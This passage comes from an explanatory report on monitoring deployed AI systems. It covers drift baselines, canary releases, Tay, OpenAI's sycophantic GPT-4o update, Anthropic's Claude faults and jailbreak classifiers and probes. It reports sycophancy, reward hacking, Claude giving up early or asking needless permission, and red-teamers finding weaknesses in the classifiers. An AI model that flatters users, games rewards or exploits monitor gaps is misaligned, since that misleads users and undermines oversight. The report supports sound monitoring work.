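A fixed reference, however, also raises alarms about legitimate changes. Suppose the assistant completes 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and 20% of requests are hard. Its overall accuracy is 72%. The assistant then improves to 85% and 45%, and users respond by giving it harder work, until half of all requests are hard. Overall accuracy falls to 65%, so a watchdog using the fixed reference reports a loss of 7 points, although the assistant is better at both kinds of task.

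This alarm would return every week until someone reset the reference, and each reset risks accepting a real decline as normal. The monitor could update the reference automatically, but only with data that have passed a check. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a monitor for corrupted inputs, so that the reference cannot drift towards the corruption.

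A drift detector needs time to collect evidence, so by the time it raises an alarm, the most recent "normal" data already include part of the change. Their program therefore leaves out the last 200 records before the estimated start of the drift. On a stream of data with one abrupt change, this reduced the error in the reference accuracy from 8.1 points to 0.3. When the change was gradual and the detector had reacted quickly, it increased the error from 0.4 points to 3.7. On a stream with repeated changes, the error was 31 points even with those records left out, because the reference period covered several different conditions.

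### Old tests, old models and small releases

An operator has several other ways to get a stable comparison. Each of them holds something different constant:

| Method | What stays the same | What it finds best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set | The tasks | A slow decline in the model | The tasks become outdated |
| Users kept on an old version | The model they use | Whether the model or the world changed | Some users get an inferior product |
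| Canary release | The time of the comparison | A sudden fault in a new version | Too short to find slow or delayed harm |

In the example with harder tasks, keeping a group of users on an old version helps separate changes in the requests from changes in the model. The old model would complete 60% of the new mix of requests, compared with 65% for the current one. Both rates are below the original 72%, so the requests have become harder, but the current model is 5 percentage points better than the old one. Neither a frozen test nor a chart of live accuracy could show both facts.

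The group needs to be a random sample, because people who volunteer for an old version may do different work from other users. It also has to be large enough, and somebody has to keep the old version running. After a few months the old model may be so poor that users start to leave, so the operator has to move the group to a newer version from time to time. This resets the reference, but much less often than every five hours.

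The main difficulty with a canary release is having enough users. Suppose a faulty version raises the complaint rate from 10% to 12%. With 1,000 canary conversations, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point from chance alone, so the fault could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 conversations, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points and the difference becomes clear. A very large service can collect that many conversations in minutes, but a small one might need days, and a model on a five-hour cycle would have been updated many more times by then.

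An operator who stops a canary before the outcomes arrive, just because its predictions differ a lot from the old model's, may be stopping a good model. Sadeghian and colleagues explain that if the world has changed sharply, a good new model should disagree with the outdated one on almost everything. They therefore look for a more specific sign of failure, which is that the new model gives the same answer to every case while the old one still gives varied answers.

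An operator can respond to an alarm by rolling the system back, but if the system keeps learning, restoring yesterday's model is not enough. Users' reactions to the faulty version may already be in the training data, so the operator has to remove those batches. A slow decline may also have begun weeks earlier, in which case the previous few versions will have the same problem. If the fault lies in the reward, as it did with Composer's broken tool calls, the restored model will learn the same behaviour again within days unless someone changes the reward first.

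### Tay: 16 hours on Twitter

Operators may have little time to catch a failure. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users fed it racist and abusive material, and it repeated some of this and posted similar messages of its own. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, by which time it had posted more than 90,000 messages, or roughly 90 a minute.

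Two days later Peter Lee, who headed Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. He wrote that the team had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before the release, but had overlooked this kind of attack. He did not name any measurement the team was watching once Tay was live, so it isn't clear whether an alarm or the public reaction led to the shutdown.

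Some obvious metrics would have been misleading, because the bot was up, replied quickly, and had a great many people talking to it. Any daily comparison would have come too late. A crude count of messages containing slurs from a list, checked every few minutes, might have caught much of the problem within the first hours, though it would have missed offensive messages in ordinary words.

Tay's learning was only part of the problem. Some of the worst messages appeared because users could tell Tay to repeat what they wrote, which could also have happened with a bot that learned nothing. Restoring the version from that morning would not have helped, because the same users could have attacked it again. In such a case the safe fallback is to switch the system off, which was easy for Microsoft because nobody depended on Tay.

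### Whether to retrain, alert or roll back

Few studies have tested which response works best after an alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues built a program that chooses among three responses, and compared it with simpler policies on 13 streams of data. Eight were real public datasets on subjects such as electricity prices and flight delays. The other five were modified versions with artificial drift or corruption. Every correct outcome arrived 800 records after the prediction.

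The program retrains the model only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the planned training data have labels, and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. If the detector has raised an alarm but either of the other conditions fails, the program alerts a person and keeps the current model. After retraining, the new model handles a fifth of the traffic and then, if it does well enough, all of it, while the old one runs in the background for comparison. The program returns to the old model if the new one is clearly worse, if the inputs look corrupted, or if the new one does worse than always guessing the most common answer.

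To compare policies, the researchers counted correct predictions and subtracted the costs. A retraining costs as much as ρ wrong predictions, an alert costs 5% of a retraining, and a rollback 20%. They had written down six hypotheses in advance, by their own account, although no dated public record confirms this. Most of them failed:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The three-response program beats simpler policies on most streams | Only partly supported. At ρ = 1 it beat all the serious alternatives on none of the 13 streams |
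| Rollback limits the damage from corrupted data | Not supported |
| Alerts prevent needless retraining without making results worse | Half supported. There was less retraining, but results were worse on four of five streams |
| The kind of drift determines which response dominates | Mostly failed. Abrupt drift, which should have caused the most retraining, caused the least |
| A canary release makes bad retraining less costly | Not tested as planned. Related tests pointed the other way |
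| Different waiting periods after a rollback speed up recovery | No effect on the planned stream |

The corruption result is the most surprising, because rollback is meant for corruption. The researchers made the corruption subtle enough to pass their input checks. The three-response program did roll back, but it scored about 25,800 points lower than a policy that retrained at every alarm and released the result immediately. That gap is nearly 5% of the stream's 539,000 records. The program beat never retraining by about 9,800 points.

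The canary seems to have done more harm than good. When the researchers removed it from the three-response program, which also removed rollback, results improved on 11 of 13 streams. Adding it to the policy of retraining at every alarm made results worse on 11 of 13. The canary rejected many new models that would have been useful, up to 57 in a single run. It also did not reliably reduce the worst failures, since adding it made the largest drop in accuracy smaller on only 6 of the 13 streams.

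The program's caution also slows its response to changes. With the standard settings, collecting enough labelled data after a change takes 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 records. The first canary stage adds 800 + 300/0.2 = 2,300, because only a fifth of the traffic goes to the new model, and the second adds 800 + 600 = 1,400. The total is 6,390 records. On the electricity data, the drift detector raised an alarm about every 1,700 records, so the program could rarely finish responding to one change before the next. On a stream of insect sensor data, where changes were at least 25,000 records apart, the program did better than retraining at every alarm.

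The choice of policy depends just as much on ρ, the number of wrong predictions considered as bad as one retraining. At ρ = 1, policies that retrain constantly unsurprisingly did best. At higher values of ρ, the three-response program beat three simpler policies at once on four streams. On one of those streams, this happened when ρ was between 41 and 1,013. Below that range it was better to retrain freely, and above it to do nothing. A company needs at least a rough estimate of its own ρ before it can choose a policy.

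Results for the hypothesis about waiting periods were mixed. The program waits after a rollback before it may retrain, but it ends the wait early if corrupted inputs have become clean again. In the planned test, neither this version nor one with a single fixed wait was still waiting when the real change arrived, so the test could not be used to compare them. The researchers then designed another stream to compare the two. On that stream, the fixed wait lasted through the change in all 30 runs, while the flexible wait ended in time and gave about 4.5 points higher accuracy. This shows that a fixed wait can delay retraining when it is needed, but not how often this happens.

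The results partly support Cursor's approach, since frequent retraining did well where it took few resources. But the experiment used small models on tables of data, and some results reversed with a different type of model. It also counted every wrong prediction equally, which would be a poor way to judge Tay's messages because some could do much more harm than others. The largest difference from Cursor's case is that the experiment used recorded data with true labels, so no retraining policy could affect later data. At Cursor, the model's behaviour shapes its own training data, and if the reward is wrong, the model just learns the wrong behaviour sooner when it is retrained more often.

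## Drops in chatbot quality that the dashboards missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users. Like Cursor, OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' reactions, but it had released only five major updates of this kind in about a year and tested each one beforehand. The April update passed those tests. Later that year Anthropic's chatbot Claude also got worse because of a fault in the software that ran the model, though the model itself had not changed. Both companies published unusually detailed reports on what their tests had measured and missed.

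### An update that did well in tests

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of an honest or useful answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT‑4o model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

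OpenAI checked new versions in four ways:

- Offline tests put fixed sets of questions to the model, on subjects such as maths, coding and general chat.
- Expert testers talked to it and judged whether it behaved well.
- Safety tests looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with it.
- An A/B test gave it to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it.

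The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions, and it released the update because users had reacted well.

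The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on those same ratings. A rating given after one reply also can't show whether a compliment that pleases someone today will irritate them by the tenth conversation. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

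The new reward was probably not the only cause. The update combined it with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday they started a rollback, which took about 24 hours. They noticed the fault within three days even though no test covered it, partly because the flattery was easy to recognise and reached a great many people at once. Users posted screenshots, and one wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according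 to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

### The checks OpenAI added

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let bad behaviour block a release even when the A/B test looked good and testers' judgement was the only evidence against the model. The second change would have mattered more in April, because there was no sycophancy score at the time.

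Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The live figures are more useful because they come from real conversations, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the fixed set.

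But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, which raises the same problem as the thumbs-up ratings. If the program that assigns the score mainly detects compliments, the model may stop complimenting users but still agree with their bad plans. Having people judge a random sample of replies would be a more independent check.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own tests the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of mental health conversations fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the drop is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. OpenAI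 measured this decline before anyone complained and released the update anyway. It did not publish comparative results on flattery, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update reduced it.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models, which include Sonnet, Opus and Haiku, on Nvidia's graphics processors and on specialised chips from Amazon (Trainium) and Google (TPUs). Users should get equally good answers from all of this hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three simultaneous failures to meet that standard.

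| Fault | Requests affected | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August | Fix released 4 September |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers produced out-of-place words | Share not published; Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| A compiler bug could discard the most probable next word | Share not published; Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

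The first fault stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. Anthropic's public notice of 9 September, quoted by Willison (2025), says this fault ended on 4 September. According to the later report, however, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September.

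The second fault was the most visible. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third problem had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, word fragment) and picks from the most probable ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable word, because two parts of the calculation used different precision and could produce different results for which word that was. They added a workaround. The following August they corrected the precision and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words, which occasionally returned completely wrong results.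 Audits in telephone exchanges could hide a memory leak in the same way.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the models, and released changes to a small canary group first. These checks missed the faults for somewhat different reasons. The routing fault grew because of a change to live traffic, and Anthropic was not running its quality tests continuously on the live system. It had no release test for unexpected characters, but has since added one. The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic also says that its benchmarks were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final program can therefore miss a bad step in a coding task.

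### What the average conceals

The size of the affected group matters even more than noise. Suppose that a model answers 90% of requests correctly, and that a fault reduces this to 50% for 1% of the requests. The overall figure becomes

0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 50% = 89.6%.

The affected group's drop of 40 percentage points lowers the average by only 0.4 points. An operator would need about 50,000 test questions to tell a 0.4-point drop from chance with reasonable confidence (three standard deviations), and most benchmarks are far smaller.

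Complaints are diluted in the same way. If users gave a thumbs-down to 1% of normal replies and 5% of replies from a faulty server (invented rates), a fault affecting 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, would raise the overall rate from 1.00% to 1.03%. Only about 4 in every 100 complaints would be related to the fault. At 16% of requests, the share it later reached, the rate would rise to 1.64%, which is hard to overlook. This fits the history quite well. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its staff did not immediately connect the jump with that day's routine traffic change.

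An average over requests also hides how a fault is distributed among users. Suppose again that the fault affects 0.8% of requests, and that each user sends 50 messages. If every message goes to a random server, about a third of users encounter the fault, nearly all of them once or twice. If each user stays with one server, 0.8% of users encounter it in every message and the rest never do. The average is the same, but those 0.8% would be right to call the product broken. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, its coding agent, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some had far more. A watchdog could detect the worst-affected users by counting users with an unusually high share of bad replies, rather than the bad replies themselves.

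Splitting a metric by subgroup can also reveal the cause of a problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI counted some of its verbal habits. A researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include that word, and its use in ChatGPT turned out to have risen by 175%. OpenAI did not find this alarming and did not investigate further until GPT-5.4, when mentions of goblins became much more common. It then split the count by the personality that users had chosen for the chatbot. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies did.

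With that clue, OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was giving higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. By then the habit had spread to replies written without that personality, probably because OpenAI had reused some of the model's output as training data. GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause, mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. The count was a simple watchdog, but it existed only because someone already suspected goblins. A program that compared the frequency of every word with the previous model's could find such a change without that suspicion, but it would also report many harmless changes that someone would have to read through.

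### Diagnosing a fault without reading conversations

Anthropic's privacy controls limit how and when its engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic says this kept engineers from examining the examples they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The reports they did receive were confusing because three bugs were producing different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, and most users had no problem.

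A program can compute some metrics without anybody reading a conversation. It can record the server group with every thumbs-down and report the rate for each group. In the complaint example, one group's rate would be five times as high as the others', although the total had hardly changed. It can also count replies that contain Thai characters when the question contained none, allowing for people who ask for translations. An engineer can use these numbers to decide where to look, but still needs a prompt that triggered an intermittent bug to reproduce it. Anthropic depends on users choosing to report such prompts, and has promised tools for working with these reports without weakening users' privacy.

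### Telling a changed model from a faulty server

The most useful metric for separating the two kinds of fault is each server group's score on a fixed set of questions that the watchdog asks continually. Suppose there are 100 groups with equal traffic, and one group's score has dropped from 90% to 50%. The watchdog asks each group 40 questions, 4,000 in all. A healthy group gets about 36 right and the faulty one about 20. If the watchdog raises an alarm whenever a group gets 28 or fewer right, it would almost certainly find the faulty group in the first round. Chance would cause a false alarm in about one round in 26, and repeating the test before alerting anyone would remove nearly all of those. This method takes less than a tenth of the questions required to detect the fault from the overall average, because the faulty group's score isn't averaged with those of the healthy groups.

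The pattern of scores then points to a cause:

| Scores on the fixed questions | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Fall in every group just after a new model is released | The new model |
| Fall in one group while others with the same model stay level | That group's hardware, settings or software |
| Stay level everywhere while complaints rise | Something the questions do not cover, or a fault outside the servers |

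Anthropic's 2025 faults belong in the second row. The GPT-4o update would have appeared in the third row, because accuracy was not the problem. It would have appeared in the first if some of the questions had tested for flattery, for example by presenting a plainly bad business plan. The first row has an exception, because a bug in a software update looks like a worse model if engineers install the update on every server at the same time. They can tell the two apart by running the previous model on the new software, or avoid the problem by updating one group of servers at a time.

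A test that gave each group of servers only its intended kind of request could have missed the routing fault throughout August, because the servers for very long requests may have worked properly on those. Test questions therefore also have to enter the way a user's request does, through the program that chooses the server. A simpler check would use the exact rule that no short request should reach a server for long ones. A program could count the requests that break this rule and raise an alarm at any number above zero. Like the rule that every busy call register must belong to a call, this one requires no judgement about the quality of an answer. The alarm would have gone off on the first day, even with only 0.8% of requests misrouted.

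In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run its quality tests continuously on its production systems. Six months later, it had to investigate another series of complaints.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, again describes three overlapping causes. All three were changes to the product built around the model. The model was not at fault, and this time neither were the servers.

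On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before answering, because long waits could make the program look frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to save money on sessions left idle for more than an hour by deleting Claude's old reasoning once when the user returned. A bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed the bug. Staff had trouble reproducing it, partly because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most sessions. They fixed it on 10 April.

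On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

By then, customers had gathered their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions and counted how often Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that her count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. This is a good simple metric, provided the same rule was already running when the count was zero. She dated the decline to around February, before the first of Anthropic's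 three changes, so either Anthropic's explanation is incomplete or some of the decline had another cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, disputed part of the analysis and said that a February change had only hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen. Other users had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether detection became faster

The reports give dates for the start of each fault and for its repair, but mostly not for the moment when someone identified it. The time to repair is therefore the best available comparison:

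| Fault | Days from start to fix or reversal |
|---|---|
| 2025: misrouted requests | 30 |
| 2025: out-of-place words | 8 |
| 2025: compiler bug (Haiku 3.5) | 9 or 10 |
| 2026: less reasoning by default | 34 |
| 2026: deleted reasoning | 15 |
| 2026: limit on length | 4 |

There is no sign of a general improvement. Three faults a year are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic was already looking for the cause of earlier complaints when the four-day case occurred. In both years, users complained for weeks before the company could confirm the problems.

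The 2025 remedies may still have been worthwhile. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could confirm immediately that the servers were unaffected, which it could not have done the previous August. Continuous tests on the servers would explain this, although the report doesn't give them as the reason. But these tests cannot find a fault in a program that runs between the user and the server.

For comparison, on 16 June 2026 about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail with an error. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) dates the start to 17:23 UTC, and the company posted its first public notice at 17:29. An ordinary watchdog needed at most six minutes to detect the problem, because the error makes each failed request easy to recognize and 10% is a large share.

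Outsiders can test the whole product, but it takes time. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. To be statistically significant, a change in the success rate must be about 13.8 percentage points over 50 tasks, 4.8 over 350, or 2.3 over 1,400. If the 3% drop from the length limit means three percentage points, the tracker would need 800 to 900 tasks to detect it. That would take more than two weeks, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. The tracker would probably never have found the bug in idle sessions, because a program that works through its tasks without a break does not leave a session idle for an hour.

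Anthropic's newer remedies address these faults more directly. It plans to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public and to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt. It also plans to wait before releasing any change that might lower quality, and then to release it gradually. Using the public version should help with bugs like the one in idle sessions, because staff will sometimes leave a session idle and return to it. The reasoning change is different because Anthropic's tests had already measured the loss, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

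## Small classifiers that read a language model's traffic

AI companies run small classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, on every exchange between a user and the model. Some replies, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, are dangerous enough that a company wants to catch every one, and so rare that a sample of the traffic would almost certainly contain none. By contrast, the server faults at Anthropic made a share of Claude's replies worse, so a program could look for them with test questions.

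### Reading the text or the activations

The more obvious design uses a separate language model to read the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used two such models. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the reply as the main model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

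Both classifiers learned from examples that another model wrote, based on a list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

The published results come from three different measurements:

| Measure | Result | How Anthropic measured it |
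|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts refused | Over 95%, against 14% without the classifiers | Generated attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, using methods left out of the training |
| Extra refusals | 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | Estimated cost per token on a sample of live traffic |

The 95% applies to those generated attempts and may not hold for what people send to the live service. The extra refusals amount to only 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be 0.2 or 0.5 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

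In an earlier test of a stricter prototype, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

The other design is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the main model's activations. These are the numbers that the model computes at each of its layers while it processes a token, and which it would otherwise discard. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results:

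p = σ(w · x + b).

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into a probability.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor to Anthropic's first system, calculates the computation needed to monitor an open model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on all the model's layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe still performs only slightly worse. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

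A probe produces a score for every token, and the designer has to decide how to combine them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several ways at Google DeepMind. Their probes looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, in short prompts and in very long ones:

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
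|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Probe using the highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

An average over the whole prompt hides a short harmful passage, just as an average over all users hides a fault that affects few of them. Taking the highest-scoring tokens has the opposite problem, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens offers 900,000 chances for a harmless one to score high by accident. The third probe is a compromise between the two, and the team selected it for further experiments. (The second and third probes are also small neural networks instead of plain weighted sums, so the way of combining scores may not explain the whole difference.)

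The false alarm rate also varies between users. The third probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless computer security questions that resembled attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 14.1%. A security engineer would therefore have far more harmless questions refused than the figures for ordinary prompts suggest.

### Ninety true alarms and five thousand false ones

Even a classifier with a very low false alarm rate raises mostly false alarms when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and a classifier detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.05% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

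In general, if a share r of exchanges is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are right is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

With 10,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, 64% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. To judge a classifier's alarms, a company therefore needs a rough idea of how common harmful exchanges are as well as the classifier's test results.

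Now suppose that a second classifier examines only the exchanges that the first one flagged, and that it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| After the second stage | 86 | 50 | 63% |

The second stage removes 4,950 false alarms and about four true ones. A single classifier could flag only one in 200,000 harmless exchanges to produce as few false alarms.

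But the 1% would be hard to achieve, because the second stage receives only exchanges that the first stage flagged, such as a student's question about a toxic gas, and these are harder to classify than random traffic. If the second stage kept 20% of the false alarms, 1,000 would remain and only 8% of the alarms would be correct. Two stages work better together if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded attempts, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did.

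The importance of false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged exchange. If the system refuses the request, 5,000 of 10 million exchanges end in an unnecessary refusal, which most companies would probably accept. If a person has to spend five minutes reading each flagged exchange, the review takes about 420 hours with the first stage alone and about 11 hours with both stages. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to computer security, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones.

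Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. If 10 million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, a random sample of 10,000 contains 0.1 of them on average, so reading samples of unflagged traffic rarely finds a missed case. This is why published detection rates come from deliberate test attempts. A classifier that judges each exchange separately can also miss harm that arises only from a sequence of actions, as can happen with AI agents.

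### Why the cheap stage comes first

If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂.

Nearly all the traffic is harmless, so the fraction e that goes to the second stage can be small, and the second stage can use a lot of compute without adding much to the total. The first stage can also have a low threshold, because a false alarm there uses some extra compute but isn't visible to users.

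Anthropic's figures fit this formula. In one version, the first stage was a separate classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. With c₂ = 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the first stage with a probe makes c₁ almost zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of the traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. The paper also reports the 77% share and the eightfold reduction.

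The second stage in this last version reads the reply together with the user's message, since some replies are recognisably harmful only next to the question. The system then combines its score with the probe's, giving them nearly equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Live requests refused | Serious weaknesses that testers found |
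|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the main model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system, which is a believable reduction.

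The claims about refusals and detection are weaker. The 87% drop in the refusal rate that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares classifiers with different lists of forbidden subjects and different thresholds. In the table, the older design refuses 0.073% of live requests, so the last system's rate is only about a third lower, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the last one.

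Anthropic measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the system scored a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The paper doesn't report how many flagged requests were harmful, so the false alarm rate could be somewhat below 0.05%.

The last column counts ways of getting detailed answers to most of the testers' forbidden questions. The last system had the lowest rate of the four, with one weakness in 198,000 attempts, but testers would have found one or none about half the time even if it were no better than the system above it. The testers' rules and rewards also differed between rounds. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on the last system without finding a method that worked on all eight questions, which is probably better evidence of its strength than the rate.

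Google DeepMind's two-stage design uses two thresholds. The system allows requests whose probe score is below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only those in between to a larger language model. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can't refuse anything without the second stage. Letting a probe decide alone saves some computing, but the upper threshold has to be very high to limit false alarms. At the 0.7% false alarm rate in the table of probes above, the system would treat 70,000 of every 10 million harmless exchanges as attacks.

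Kramár and colleagues report that a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their error score counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The margins of error overlap for most of the settings they compared, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has used the findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, not from public traffic.

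### Data that belong to someone else

A classifier that reads only the text of a reply can't reliably recognise a data leak, because whether the reply is a leak depends on who receives it. Instructions for a weapon are different because they are harmful whoever reads them.

Scanners for personal data search a reply before the user sees it. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter of course material on AI and personal data, recommends two kinds. One uses regular expressions, which are patterns such as "16 digits in groups of four". The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, so a scanner can check it and dismiss about nine in ten random numbers of that length. The other uses named-entity detection, in which a small language model marks names, places and organisations. It can find an address in the middle of a sentence, but it will also mark the names of characters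 in a novel.

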